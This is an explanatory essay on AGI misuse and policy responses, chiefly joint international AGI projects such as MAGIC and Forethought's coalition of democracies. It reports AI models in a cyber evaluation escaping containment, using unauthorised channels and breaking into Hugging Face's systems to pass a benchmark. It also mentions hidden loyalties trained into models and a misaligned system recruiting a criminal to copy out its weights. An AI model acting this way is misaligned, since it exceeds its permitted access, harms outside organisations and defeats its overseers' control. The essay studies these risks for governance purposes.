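# International collaboration, continuous monitoring and public education as responses to the misuse of artificial general intelligence

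## What AGI misuse is and where the three responses act

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The longer technical paper behind it, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on "Exceptional AGI", a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This higher bar matters for misuse because a system that outperforms nearly every virologist might help someone make a virus, while one with an average adult's grasp of virology would not. Experts disagree about whether any existing system meets either definition, so the evidence on misuse comes from the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 and applies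 to AGI only indirectly.

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to keep people from using AGI to deliberately cause great harm. Three proposals often appear together: international collaboration in building or overseeing AGI; continuous monitoring of models, users and chips; and public education. Each interferes with misuse at a different point, and how much it can help depends on what happens at the other points.

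### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that "harmful" is a value judgement, which makes misuse a political concept, and people would disagree about some cases. Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* reports that the AI company Anthropic counted as misuse a China-based actor's use of its Claude models to work on an anti-torpedo system for the Chinese navy, though the navy would presumably call that work defence.

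Shah and colleagues add the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. That suits a company thinking about its customers, but it excludes a government that builds its own model and uses it against dissidents. A broader definition covers that government by defining misuse as harm that a person, group or state intentionally causes by using an AI system. This definition is better for judging proposals that would give states AGI.

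Shah and colleagues divide the risks of AI into four areas, one of which is misuse. They sort the risks mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies depend on that.

- Misuse: the user is the adversary. A hacker has an AI system help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human checking although it has the information that they are wrong.
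- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it. An AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: the harm grows out of the dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. A gradual handover of political and economic decisions to AI is an example.

These categories can overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not claim otherwise. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy out its weights (the learned parameters that make up a model), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

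In 2026, hackers used Claude to attack a company that provides software over the internet. According to Hindustan Times, they took data belonging to around 200 of its customer organisations within about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In most of the other hacking operations Anthropic described, people set the targets and reviewed the results, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*. The degree of automation doesn't affect whether an attack counts as misuse. This one does because somebody wanted the data and used AI to take it.

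The other case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later explained that it had been running the models with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation. By its account, they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. The models were trying to pass a benchmark called ExploitGym, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

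No person intended this harm, so it is not misuse, even though it resembled a burglary to the victim. Fortune raised the possibility that the models did not regard what they were doing as cheating, which might suggest a mistake rather than misalignment. But Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very broadly, to cover harm caused by something in the model or its training rather than by some outside fact that the model lacked. If training had taught the models to seek a pass by any available route, the break-in counts as misalignment under their definition. OpenAI also called the actions misaligned with the assigned tasks. The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters considerably when choosing safeguards. Checking customers' identities might have hindered the data thieves but would have been pointless at Hugging Face, where the only "customer" was the developer. Closely monitoring what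 the agents were doing could have caught both.

Preventing misalignment would not by itself prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that there is a tradeoff between the two risks, because an AGI that faithfully does what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for terrible things. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that techniques without this effect are possible in principle.

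### The main kinds of misuse and the evidence for them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey. More than 100 experts helped write it, and it covers evidence published before December 2025. Most of the information about the months since then comes from developers' reports on abuse of their own products.

Cyberattacks are the best-documented form of AI misuse. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, and cited a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They left open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Medium- and high-risk actors made up 33% of the cases in the first half of that period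 and 56% in the second, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers used AI less for phishing and more for moving around inside networks they had already broken into. Anthropic's investigators concluded that less skilled people can now use AI to do work that used to require technical knowledge. The sample contains only accounts Anthropic caught and could study in detail, so part of the shift may reflect what the company had learned to look for.

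A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), also shows a rise in reported attacks. It lists 177 with stated or credibly suspected AI use from January to 17 November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out attack work itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 in 2025. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that it counts published reports. Growing press interest would therefore raise the count even if the number of attacks held steady. Only 57 of the 289 entries since 2023 have two or more independent publishers behind them.

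Biological and chemical weapons could cause much greater harm, but the evidence is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an international group of experts warned in April 2026 that improving AI capabilities in tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

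*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The main endpoint was completion of the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

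The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people in either group finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of statistical significance, and more of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model and reported that the models frequently gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

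The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. It is weak evidence about later models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial also did not test people who already have training, and it has little bearing on them because they can tell a wrong answer from a right one. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*. "Could support" is a weak phrase, and the cases do not establish that anyone meant harm.

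Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but systematic data on how often this happens and how much harm it does are lacking. They also found that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples of both fraud and mass persuasion, including a network of fake dating apps and the use of Claude by state propaganda institutions. It also describes surveillance systems that operators built to identify and monitor dissidents. Such repression is a distinct problem because the state that commits it may also be the authority in charge of preventing misuse.

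Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable and novel, not typical. Only one, which concerned the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved its strongest models. The stricter safeguards on those models may have worked, or attackers may have found the weaker models good enough or used the stronger ones without Anthropic noticing.

How AGI would change the risk of misuse is a matter of argument. Shah and colleagues observe that law, police and intelligence services already prevent most deliberate large-scale harm by making it impossible or unattractive. AGI could give one user weapons expertise and a large workforce. It could help that user avoid detection, though it could also help the police, and it could change faster than defensive institutions can adapt. It would also remove the need for accomplices, which deserves more weight than it usually gets because each accomplice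 is someone who might refuse to take part or reveal the plot.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" that runs from capabilities through the misuse itself to the harm and then society's response. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the later part more finely into the harmful use, the initial harm and the wider impact that follows. For example, a company that makes its employees' contact details hard to find obstructs targeted phishing before the attacker sends the first message. Combining the two accounts gives a chain with four links, all of which must hold for misuse to do damage: someone wants to do harm, obtains a capable enough system, is not stopped, and attacks a target that does not withstand the attack.

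The three responses act on different links.

Through international collaboration, states could build AGI together in a single project that they govern jointly. They could also share safety research and test models across borders, or set up an oversight body that makes rules for developers and checks compliance without building AGI itself. Collaboration would affect misuse mainly by limiting access. Fewer organisations would hold a dangerous system, and those that did would guard it to a common standard.

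Continuous monitoring means watching models, users or computing facilities throughout development and use, whereas a conventional safety test happens once, before release. Anthropic was doing this when it closed the 832 accounts and when it disrupted a largely automated espionage campaign in November 2025. Monitoring users makes it more likely that someone stops an attack under way, while monitoring chips works earlier, by affecting who can train a capable system.

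Public education means teaching people what AI can do, how to judge what it produces and how to recognise manipulation. It also covers professional norms, for instance among biologists and programmers, and voters pressing their governments for protection. Its direct effect is to help the targets of an attack protect themselves, as when someone hangs up on a cloned voice asking for money. Informed people can do far less to protect themselves from a pathogen or an attack on a power station, and their influence over those threats is mostly political.

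A small example with invented numbers shows how the links combine.

| Factor | Invented value | Result so far | Response that lowers it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or groups who want to do serious harm with AI in a given year | 1,000 | 1,000 actors | None |
| Share who obtain a capable enough system | 20% | 200 actors | International collaboration |
| Share of these whom nobody stops | 30% | 60 attacks | Continuous monitoring |
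| Share of attacks that the target fails to absorb | 10% | 6 successful attacks | Public education |
| Damage per successful attack | $50 million | $300 million | None |

Expected harm is the product of the five values, or $300 million a year. If monitoring halves the share of attackers whom nobody stops, from 30% to 15%, expected harm falls to $150 million. Halving either the share who obtain a system or the share of attacks that get past the target has the same effect, and halving all three shares reduces expected harm to $37.5 million. The main reason to propose the responses together is that they can help a lot in combination even if none is very good by itself.

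An equal cut is worth the same at any link in the chain, so the choice of link should depend on the drawbacks of acting there. The main drawback is what Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", meaning that nearly every measure against bad uses also hinders good ones. They suggest weighing the harm of the misuses against the value of the legitimate uses, and considering how precisely a measure targets the misuses. Measures late in the chain tend to be more precise, because more is known by then. A developer cannot easily tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a thief or from the network's own security staff, but an investigator who has the stolen data can. Restrictions on access are less precise, and Anderljung and Hazell reserve them for cases where later defences are inadequate, the harm is very large, or the restriction barely affects ordinary use.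 By that standard, the case for restricting access is much stronger for biological weapons than for scam emails.

### When multiplying the factors misleads

The shares differ between actors, but the calculation applies them equally to everyone. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 actors are professional teams, perhaps working for a state. All ten obtain a system, nine escape being stopped, and half of those nine succeed, which makes 4.5 successful attacks a year on average. The other 990 actors account for the remaining 1.5. The overall shares in the table are still 20%, 30% and 10%. If monitoring halves the number of amateurs who get through but misses the professionals, successful attacks fall from 6 to 5.25, a cut of an eighth rather than the half that simple multiplication would give.

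Pressure on one link can also undermine control at another. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and that people can run it where no provider is watching. If strict identity checks drive attackers from a company's service to a downloaded model, the share of them who obtain a capable system may fall slightly while the share who go unstopped rises. Conversely, if only a handful of organisations hold the most capable systems, monitoring improves without extra spending because there are fewer places to watch.

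Averages are least useful where a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. If 200 actors each have an independent 1% chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills on a vast scale, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Halving each actor's chance to 0.5% halves the expected number of attacks from two to one, but the chance of at least one falls only to about 63%. To get it below 10%, each actor's chance would have to drop to roughly one in 1,900.

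## Building AGI in one joint international project

In a joint project, several states own or govern one organisation that develops advanced AI. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in June 1946. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, including uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also do its own research, because Baruch thought it had to be at the forefront of the science to recognise misuse. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

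The plan failed because the two main powers disagreed about the veto and about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons before any controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. The Commission approved the plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

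Historians disagree about whether the United States or the Soviet Union seriously wanted an agreement, but the terms of the Baruch Plan made one unlikely anyway. The United States asked the Soviet Union to stop developing nuclear weapons and submit to inspection while the United States still had its own, and the Soviet Union had good reason to think it could catch up. A country that led in AGI and asked others to stop would be making much the same offer. The campaign page *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* nevertheless names the Baruch Plan as one of its models.

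### What a "CERN for AI" can mean

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a more popular model. Governments founded it in 1954 to pay for research that none of them could afford alone. According to the British policy institute Chatham House, each member state has one vote in CERN's council, which decides by simple majority.

People use the term "CERN for AI" for projects that have little in common. Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that versions differ in how far they consolidate AI development, whether they replace or complement existing companies, and how they commercialise the results. He isn't sure he wants to keep using the term.

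The joint institution that Chatham House examines is a shared centre for safety research. It would have its own computers, develop benchmarks and auditing tools, and negotiate access to companies' models for researchers to test. It probably wouldn't control the most capable systems, so it would have little direct effect on who can misuse them. Chatham House therefore leaves harmful misuse to national and local regulation. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* and Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) also argue for international research bodies.

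The phrase "CERN for AI" can also refer to shared computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that such a body could simply provide computing resources to any large AI research project. The European Commission used the comparison in this sense in February 2025, when it announced a plan to help fund AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for European researchers and companies. Such a programme may help science and European industry by widening access to computing power, but it does nothing to restrict dangerous models.

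Some countries outside the United States and China might build a frontier laboratory together to compete with the existing ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme et al., 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models and is essential for protecting its members' sovereignty. KAIST, a Korean university, has promoted a framework in which countries share computing infrastructure, data and researchers, according to AlphaGalileo's *KAIST Proposes a Multinational AI Cooperation Strategy Beyond U.S.–China Dominance*. Public AI (2025) describes an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker that caught up with its American competitors. These are fully joint projects, but each would add one more organisation holding a dangerous model.

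Only a joint project that replaces other developers would make AGI harder for malicious people to obtain, so the rest of this section is about that kind. States could also choose an oversight body that doesn't build AGI, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield (2025) includes both such a body and a US-led allied partnership among the four possible institutions he considers in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

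### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban elsewhere

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most restrictive version. MAGIC would be the only institution that could legally develop advanced AI. Its member states would prohibit everyone else from using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, and would have cloud providers block such training runs. Specialised AI systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

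The consortium would first experiment with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, looking for designs whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. It would build more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

Membership would be open to every country. The United States and China might lead a first coalition, but they would need to commit early and credibly to letting others join. Joining the ban would not give a country access to the research. MAGIC would select scientists for their expertise and put them through security checks, while trying to represent many countries.

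The trained models would stay inside one of the most secure facilities on Earth, in a geopolitically neutral place and without an internet connection. Scientists would see only the parts of the work they needed. They would accept lifestyle monitoring, non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences, and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that such centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a somewhat less secure alternative.

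All members would share the benefits equitably. The consortium would first share scientific results, such as medical discoveries, because these cost almost nothing to pass on to another country. If it later produced general systems safe enough to deploy, the members would also share the economic gains.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether the ban is politically feasible, and they do not give a voting rule. The lack of a voting rule is a serious omission in a proposal about misuse, because somebody would have to decide when a system is safe and who may use it. Everything the consortium does to keep outsiders away from its models increases the power of whoever makes those decisions.

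### Forethought's coalition of democracies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, goes into much more detail about votes in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The paper's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and access to the technology. Their votes depended on how much they used the system, which at first gave the United States 60.1% of the vote.

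The interim agreements kept the US share at or above 50.5%, so the United States could block anything. To pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some of the Europeans. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

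Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure to AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could buy a share and join later. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip industry, so that China is more likely to join.

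The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that obey the project's rules would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population, while later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have none. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Such decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, what values to train into it and whether a country is in good standing.

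The requirement for two thirds of the votes may restrain the United States less than it appears to. If votes count as a share of all the equity, the United States needs almost all of the other founders' 15%. But if only the equity issued so far counts, the United States starts with 52 points out of 77, or 67.5%, and needs no other founder's votes. The same would be true if companies later bought all of the remaining 23%, since their equity carries no votes. The only real check would then be the requirement that six founders agree. Forethought's draft treaty omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so using the text as it stands could leave the allies without a veto.

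The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop models, which the project would own. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take sole control. Forethought suspects that the United States might not accept this, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

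Forethought also proposes encrypting the model's weights with a key that only six or more founders together could recover, using a standard cryptographic method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would choose a polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and would give each of the nine founders its value at a different nonzero point. Any six founders could combine their values to work out the polynomial and therefore the key, but five would learn nothing about the key because their values are consistent with every possible key.

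Splitting the key protects the stored copies of the weights. But a data centre normally has to hold the weights in usable form to run the model, and an operator could copy them then without anyone else's part of the key. Destroying the chips afterwards would not destroy that copy. Close supervision of the machines would therefore matter at least as much as the cryptography.

Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had not attacked members and had verifiably not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to approved models and a promise that the project's AI would not violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

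### An international laboratory compared with a national one

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, a paper from the Canadian Centre for International Governance Innovation, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) start from the possibility that states will come to want very ambitious cooperation on AI safety. They compare the advantages of an international laboratory with those of a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". They draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for ideas about governance and daily operation. They also consider how the laboratory would protect the details of its research, and how it would identify and respond to global security threats from advanced AI.

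Biosafety is a better model for preventing leaks than for preventing deliberate misuse by the owners. Strict containment keeps a pathogen away from outsiders and careless staff, but it does not limit what a government does with its own laboratory. Countries also run many such laboratories separately, so they are a precedent for operating a dangerous facility but offer little guidance on how rival states could own one together.

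A national project could adopt many of the same internal safeguards. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes what the US government would need if it took direct control of AGI development. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to block new training runs, protected channels for staff who object, and thresholds at which work must stop. She also suggests that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. If it does, the US could establish a monopoly without a treaty, at least within its own borders.

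### The argument for a joint project

As a response to misuse, the case for a joint project depends on four premises.

1. People who want to misuse AGI need access to it.
2. One developer can control access better than many competing developers can.
3. A developer that several states govern is less likely to misuse AGI itself than one that answers to a single state or company.
4. States can set the project up in time, and it can keep others from building AGI.

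Together, these premises imply that a joint project would make the misuse of AGI less common. A monopoly held by one state could also satisfy the premise about controlling access, so involving other states must be justified on the grounds that it reduces abuse by the project's owners or makes a worldwide ban easier to achieve.

#### Access to AGI

Keeping AGI out of people's reach would prevent them from misusing it, but they can also do a lot of harm with weaker models. Almost all the abuse that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved models weaker than its best. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not want to dismiss the misuse of models below MAGIC's threshold, but regard such models as largely controllable because they act under supervision. That view has become harder to defend since 2026, when AI agents did most of the work in the theft of a software company's customer data. MAGIC could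 have prevented the theft only if its threshold had been low enough to forbid the model the thieves used.

The gap between AGI and what outsiders can build would also shrink as better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a model of given ability. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time in response. That helps, but the ban would then cover more and more ordinary researchers and would be harder to enforce. MAGIC could shrink the gap further if it found ways to get the same ability from smaller models, because others could apply them to the largest existing models. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries.

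Even if only one project could build AGI, people outside it could still misuse it. Forethought's project would sell access to its models, and some customers would be criminals or would have their accounts stolen by criminals. It would therefore need the same identity checks and monitoring as AI companies do now. MAGIC could avoid this problem while it released only scientific results, but the world would miss most of AGI's benefits. Once members deployed general systems, MAGIC would face the same problem.

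The premise therefore holds best for the worst kinds of misuse, for which weaker models are not enough. It gives hardly any reason to expect less fraud or ordinary hacking.

#### One target for theft

A single developer can guard its models more easily because it has fewer sites to defend, has no competitor pressing it to release early, and can get help from governments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government assistance, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that ensuring security would be relatively efficient in one institution.

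As a hypothetical example, if five companies each have an independent 5% chance per year of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project with equally good security would have a 5% chance. But a joint project involves many governments, whose officials and contractors could leak the model. If each of nine founding governments independently had a 3% chance of leaking the whole model, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%, which would cancel the advantage.

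Splitting the key to the weights would prevent one disloyal government from giving away a stored model, but it would protect less well against theft from the machines that run the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes what a major state could do to a central project over several years. Its hackers could attack the computers while its spies recruited staff at every level and its engineers tampered with hardware before delivery. Specialists could also work out details of the model's design from the facility's power use and electromagnetic emissions. A single project would attract all the effort that a state would otherwise divide among five companies, and if the project was well ahead of everyone else, the thief would get a better model.

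The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, failed to keep its work secret from the Soviet Union. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and the bomb they tested in 1949 closely followed the American design. The project is therefore a poor example for Hausenloy and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that governments can keep a large secret. Stolen model weights could be used sooner than the bomb design was, because a thief needs only enough chips to run them, while the Soviet Union needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium.

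A single project might still suffer fewer thefts than several companies would. The greater danger is that even one theft would give the thief the most capable model in the world.

#### Concentration of power

Forethought gives two reasons to expect less abuse from a coalition of democracies than from one country. Each member would fear domination by the others and so would insist on checks. Leaders who want to rule as dictators are also fairly unusual in democracies, so a coalition is less likely to have such leaders in most of its member countries than a single country is to have one.

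Both reasons are plausible, but they apply mainly to abuse within the coalition. Members might readily agree to spy on outsiders or coerce them. Countries outside the coalition would have the project's promise to respect their sovereignty, but no kill switch and no part of the key. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to achieve any meaningful international control.

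The main objection is that a monopoly would leave nobody able to resist an abuse, such as a government capturing the project and turning its system against opponents. If several organisations had AGI, that government might face others with similar systems. A monopoly could therefore make abuse less likely but more damaging. If it halved the chance of a seizure of power but tripled the resulting harm, the expected harm would be one and a half times as large.

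Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of its project compared with regulated companies. Besides the kill switches and encrypted weights, it proposes that the founders approve constraints on the AI's loyalties, to prevent a model from serving any single country or person. In principle this is the best of the safeguards, because people plotting a coup would lose labour they need if the model refused to help. Its value depends on whether the founders can check that nobody has trained a hidden loyalty into the model. The US-based company doing the training would have the best opportunity to add one.

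*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading influence through share ownership instead. Companies would go on developing AGI under government rules, but people and institutions all over the world could own shares in them, with stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. If there were several companies, power would remain divided among them, but a model could leak from any of them. Shareholders also have less direct means than governments of stopping a state that wants to misuse the technology.

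If its checks work, a coalition is probably less likely than a single government to use AGI against its members' citizens, but this does not mean that joint control makes AGI safe from abuse by states.

#### Time and competitors

Intelsat shows that governments can move quickly. The US Congress passed the law behind it in August 1962, before any discussion with other countries, and the members signed the interim agreements two years later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited region of the world by 1969. Forethought attributes the speed to strong American motivation, a small group of negotiating countries and a decision to leave the hardest questions to a later treaty. Its draft for AGI does the same, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

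Conditions for a joint satellite project were unusually favourable in the 1960s. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get. In AI, the United States depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan to produce its chips. This dependence gives allies more bargaining power and the United States more reason to want a deal, but Forethought expects it could also make the negotiations longer. The military importance of AGI would make the United States less willing to share it. Governments also knew satellites well because they had paid for much of the research. In AI, private companies hold most of the expertise and almost all the chips.

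Chatham House points to long delays and cost overruns in big scientific collaborations. CERN's Large Hadron Collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers over a decade to design and build. A data centre can grow much faster because operators can add chips in stages. Persuading companies and researchers to hand over work they could continue for themselves might take longer.

A joint project starting from nothing would have little hope of overtaking the leading companies while they kept working. MAGIC therefore needs a ban on rival development from the start, especially since it would begin with GPT-4-level models and go further only after proving them safe. Forethought would instead hire the leading companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and admits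 that investing that much in one project might be politically difficult for governments. Larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. Forethought would gladly accept this in exchange for more control, including the ability to stop and start, but AGI's earlier arrival would give police, hospitals and software companies less time to prepare for misuse.

States excluded from the project might race harder. According to Outlook Business' *Why AI's Future Can't Follow the Manhattan Project*, the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that a Manhattan-style race to AGI could lead to pre-emptive military action. Their warning also applies to a coalition if China sees it as an American project with allies. Forethought hopes to reduce the danger by sharing profits with outside states that comply and by inviting China to join. The Baruch Plan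 is a discouraging precedent for that invitation. China would have to stop its own frontier training first and trust a project in which the United States had most of the votes.

Goldstein and Salib argued in a 2025 LawAI commentary that the United States and China should jointly establish and run the world's best AI laboratory. They think disarmament is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons, because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up much of the economic growth it hoped for, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on other things. A shared laboratory would let both countries keep the growth while removing part of their reason to race. It would also give an authoritarian government partial control of AGI, which is why Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies.

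A project that started in time might still lose its monopoly. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The permanent agreements of 1973 then capped the US vote at 40% and created a procedure for approving separate systems. Regional competitors appeared, and Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. The gradual loss of control did little harm with satellites, but one uncontrolled competitor would be enough to cause serious harm if its model could help make a weapon. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes a possible future in which competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first.

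Voting could cause trouble in an emergency, such as when criminals find a way to make a deployed model help them. Forethought's list of major decisions covers when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one. Withdrawal would presumably need only a simple majority, so the United States could order it within hours. If the United States opposed a withdrawal, the other members could force it only by using the kill switches.

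The premise about timing and competitors has the least support of the four. The MAGIC proposal largely assumes it, and Intelsat is much better evidence for a quick agreement than for a lasting monopoly. Preventing others from training AGI would depend on detecting large concentrations of chips, which is a separate problem from designing the project.

### Forethought's comparison with the alternatives

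Forethought judges its coalition against the arrangements it considers realistic, because a flawed joint project could still be better than what would otherwise happen.

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Project run by the US government alone | Less risk of dictatorship by one country; more legitimacy; more likely to share benefits; possibly a larger lead, with more time to pause | More bureaucracy, which could cause delay or dangerous mistakes; more people to keep secrets |
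| Private companies under regulation | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing; more government help with security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| Global project led by the UN | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

Forethought tentatively considers the coalition the most desirable feasible option. The ranking could differ if misuse were the only concern. Against criminals and terrorists, a US-only project would do about as well as the coalition, and perhaps slightly better because fewer people would have access. The coalition would do more to restrain the US government. It would also do more than regulated companies to keep AGI from outsiders, but it would leave fewer independent organisations able to resist abuse by its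 owners. A UN-led project that included China could face the least outside competition, if governments could ever agree to it.

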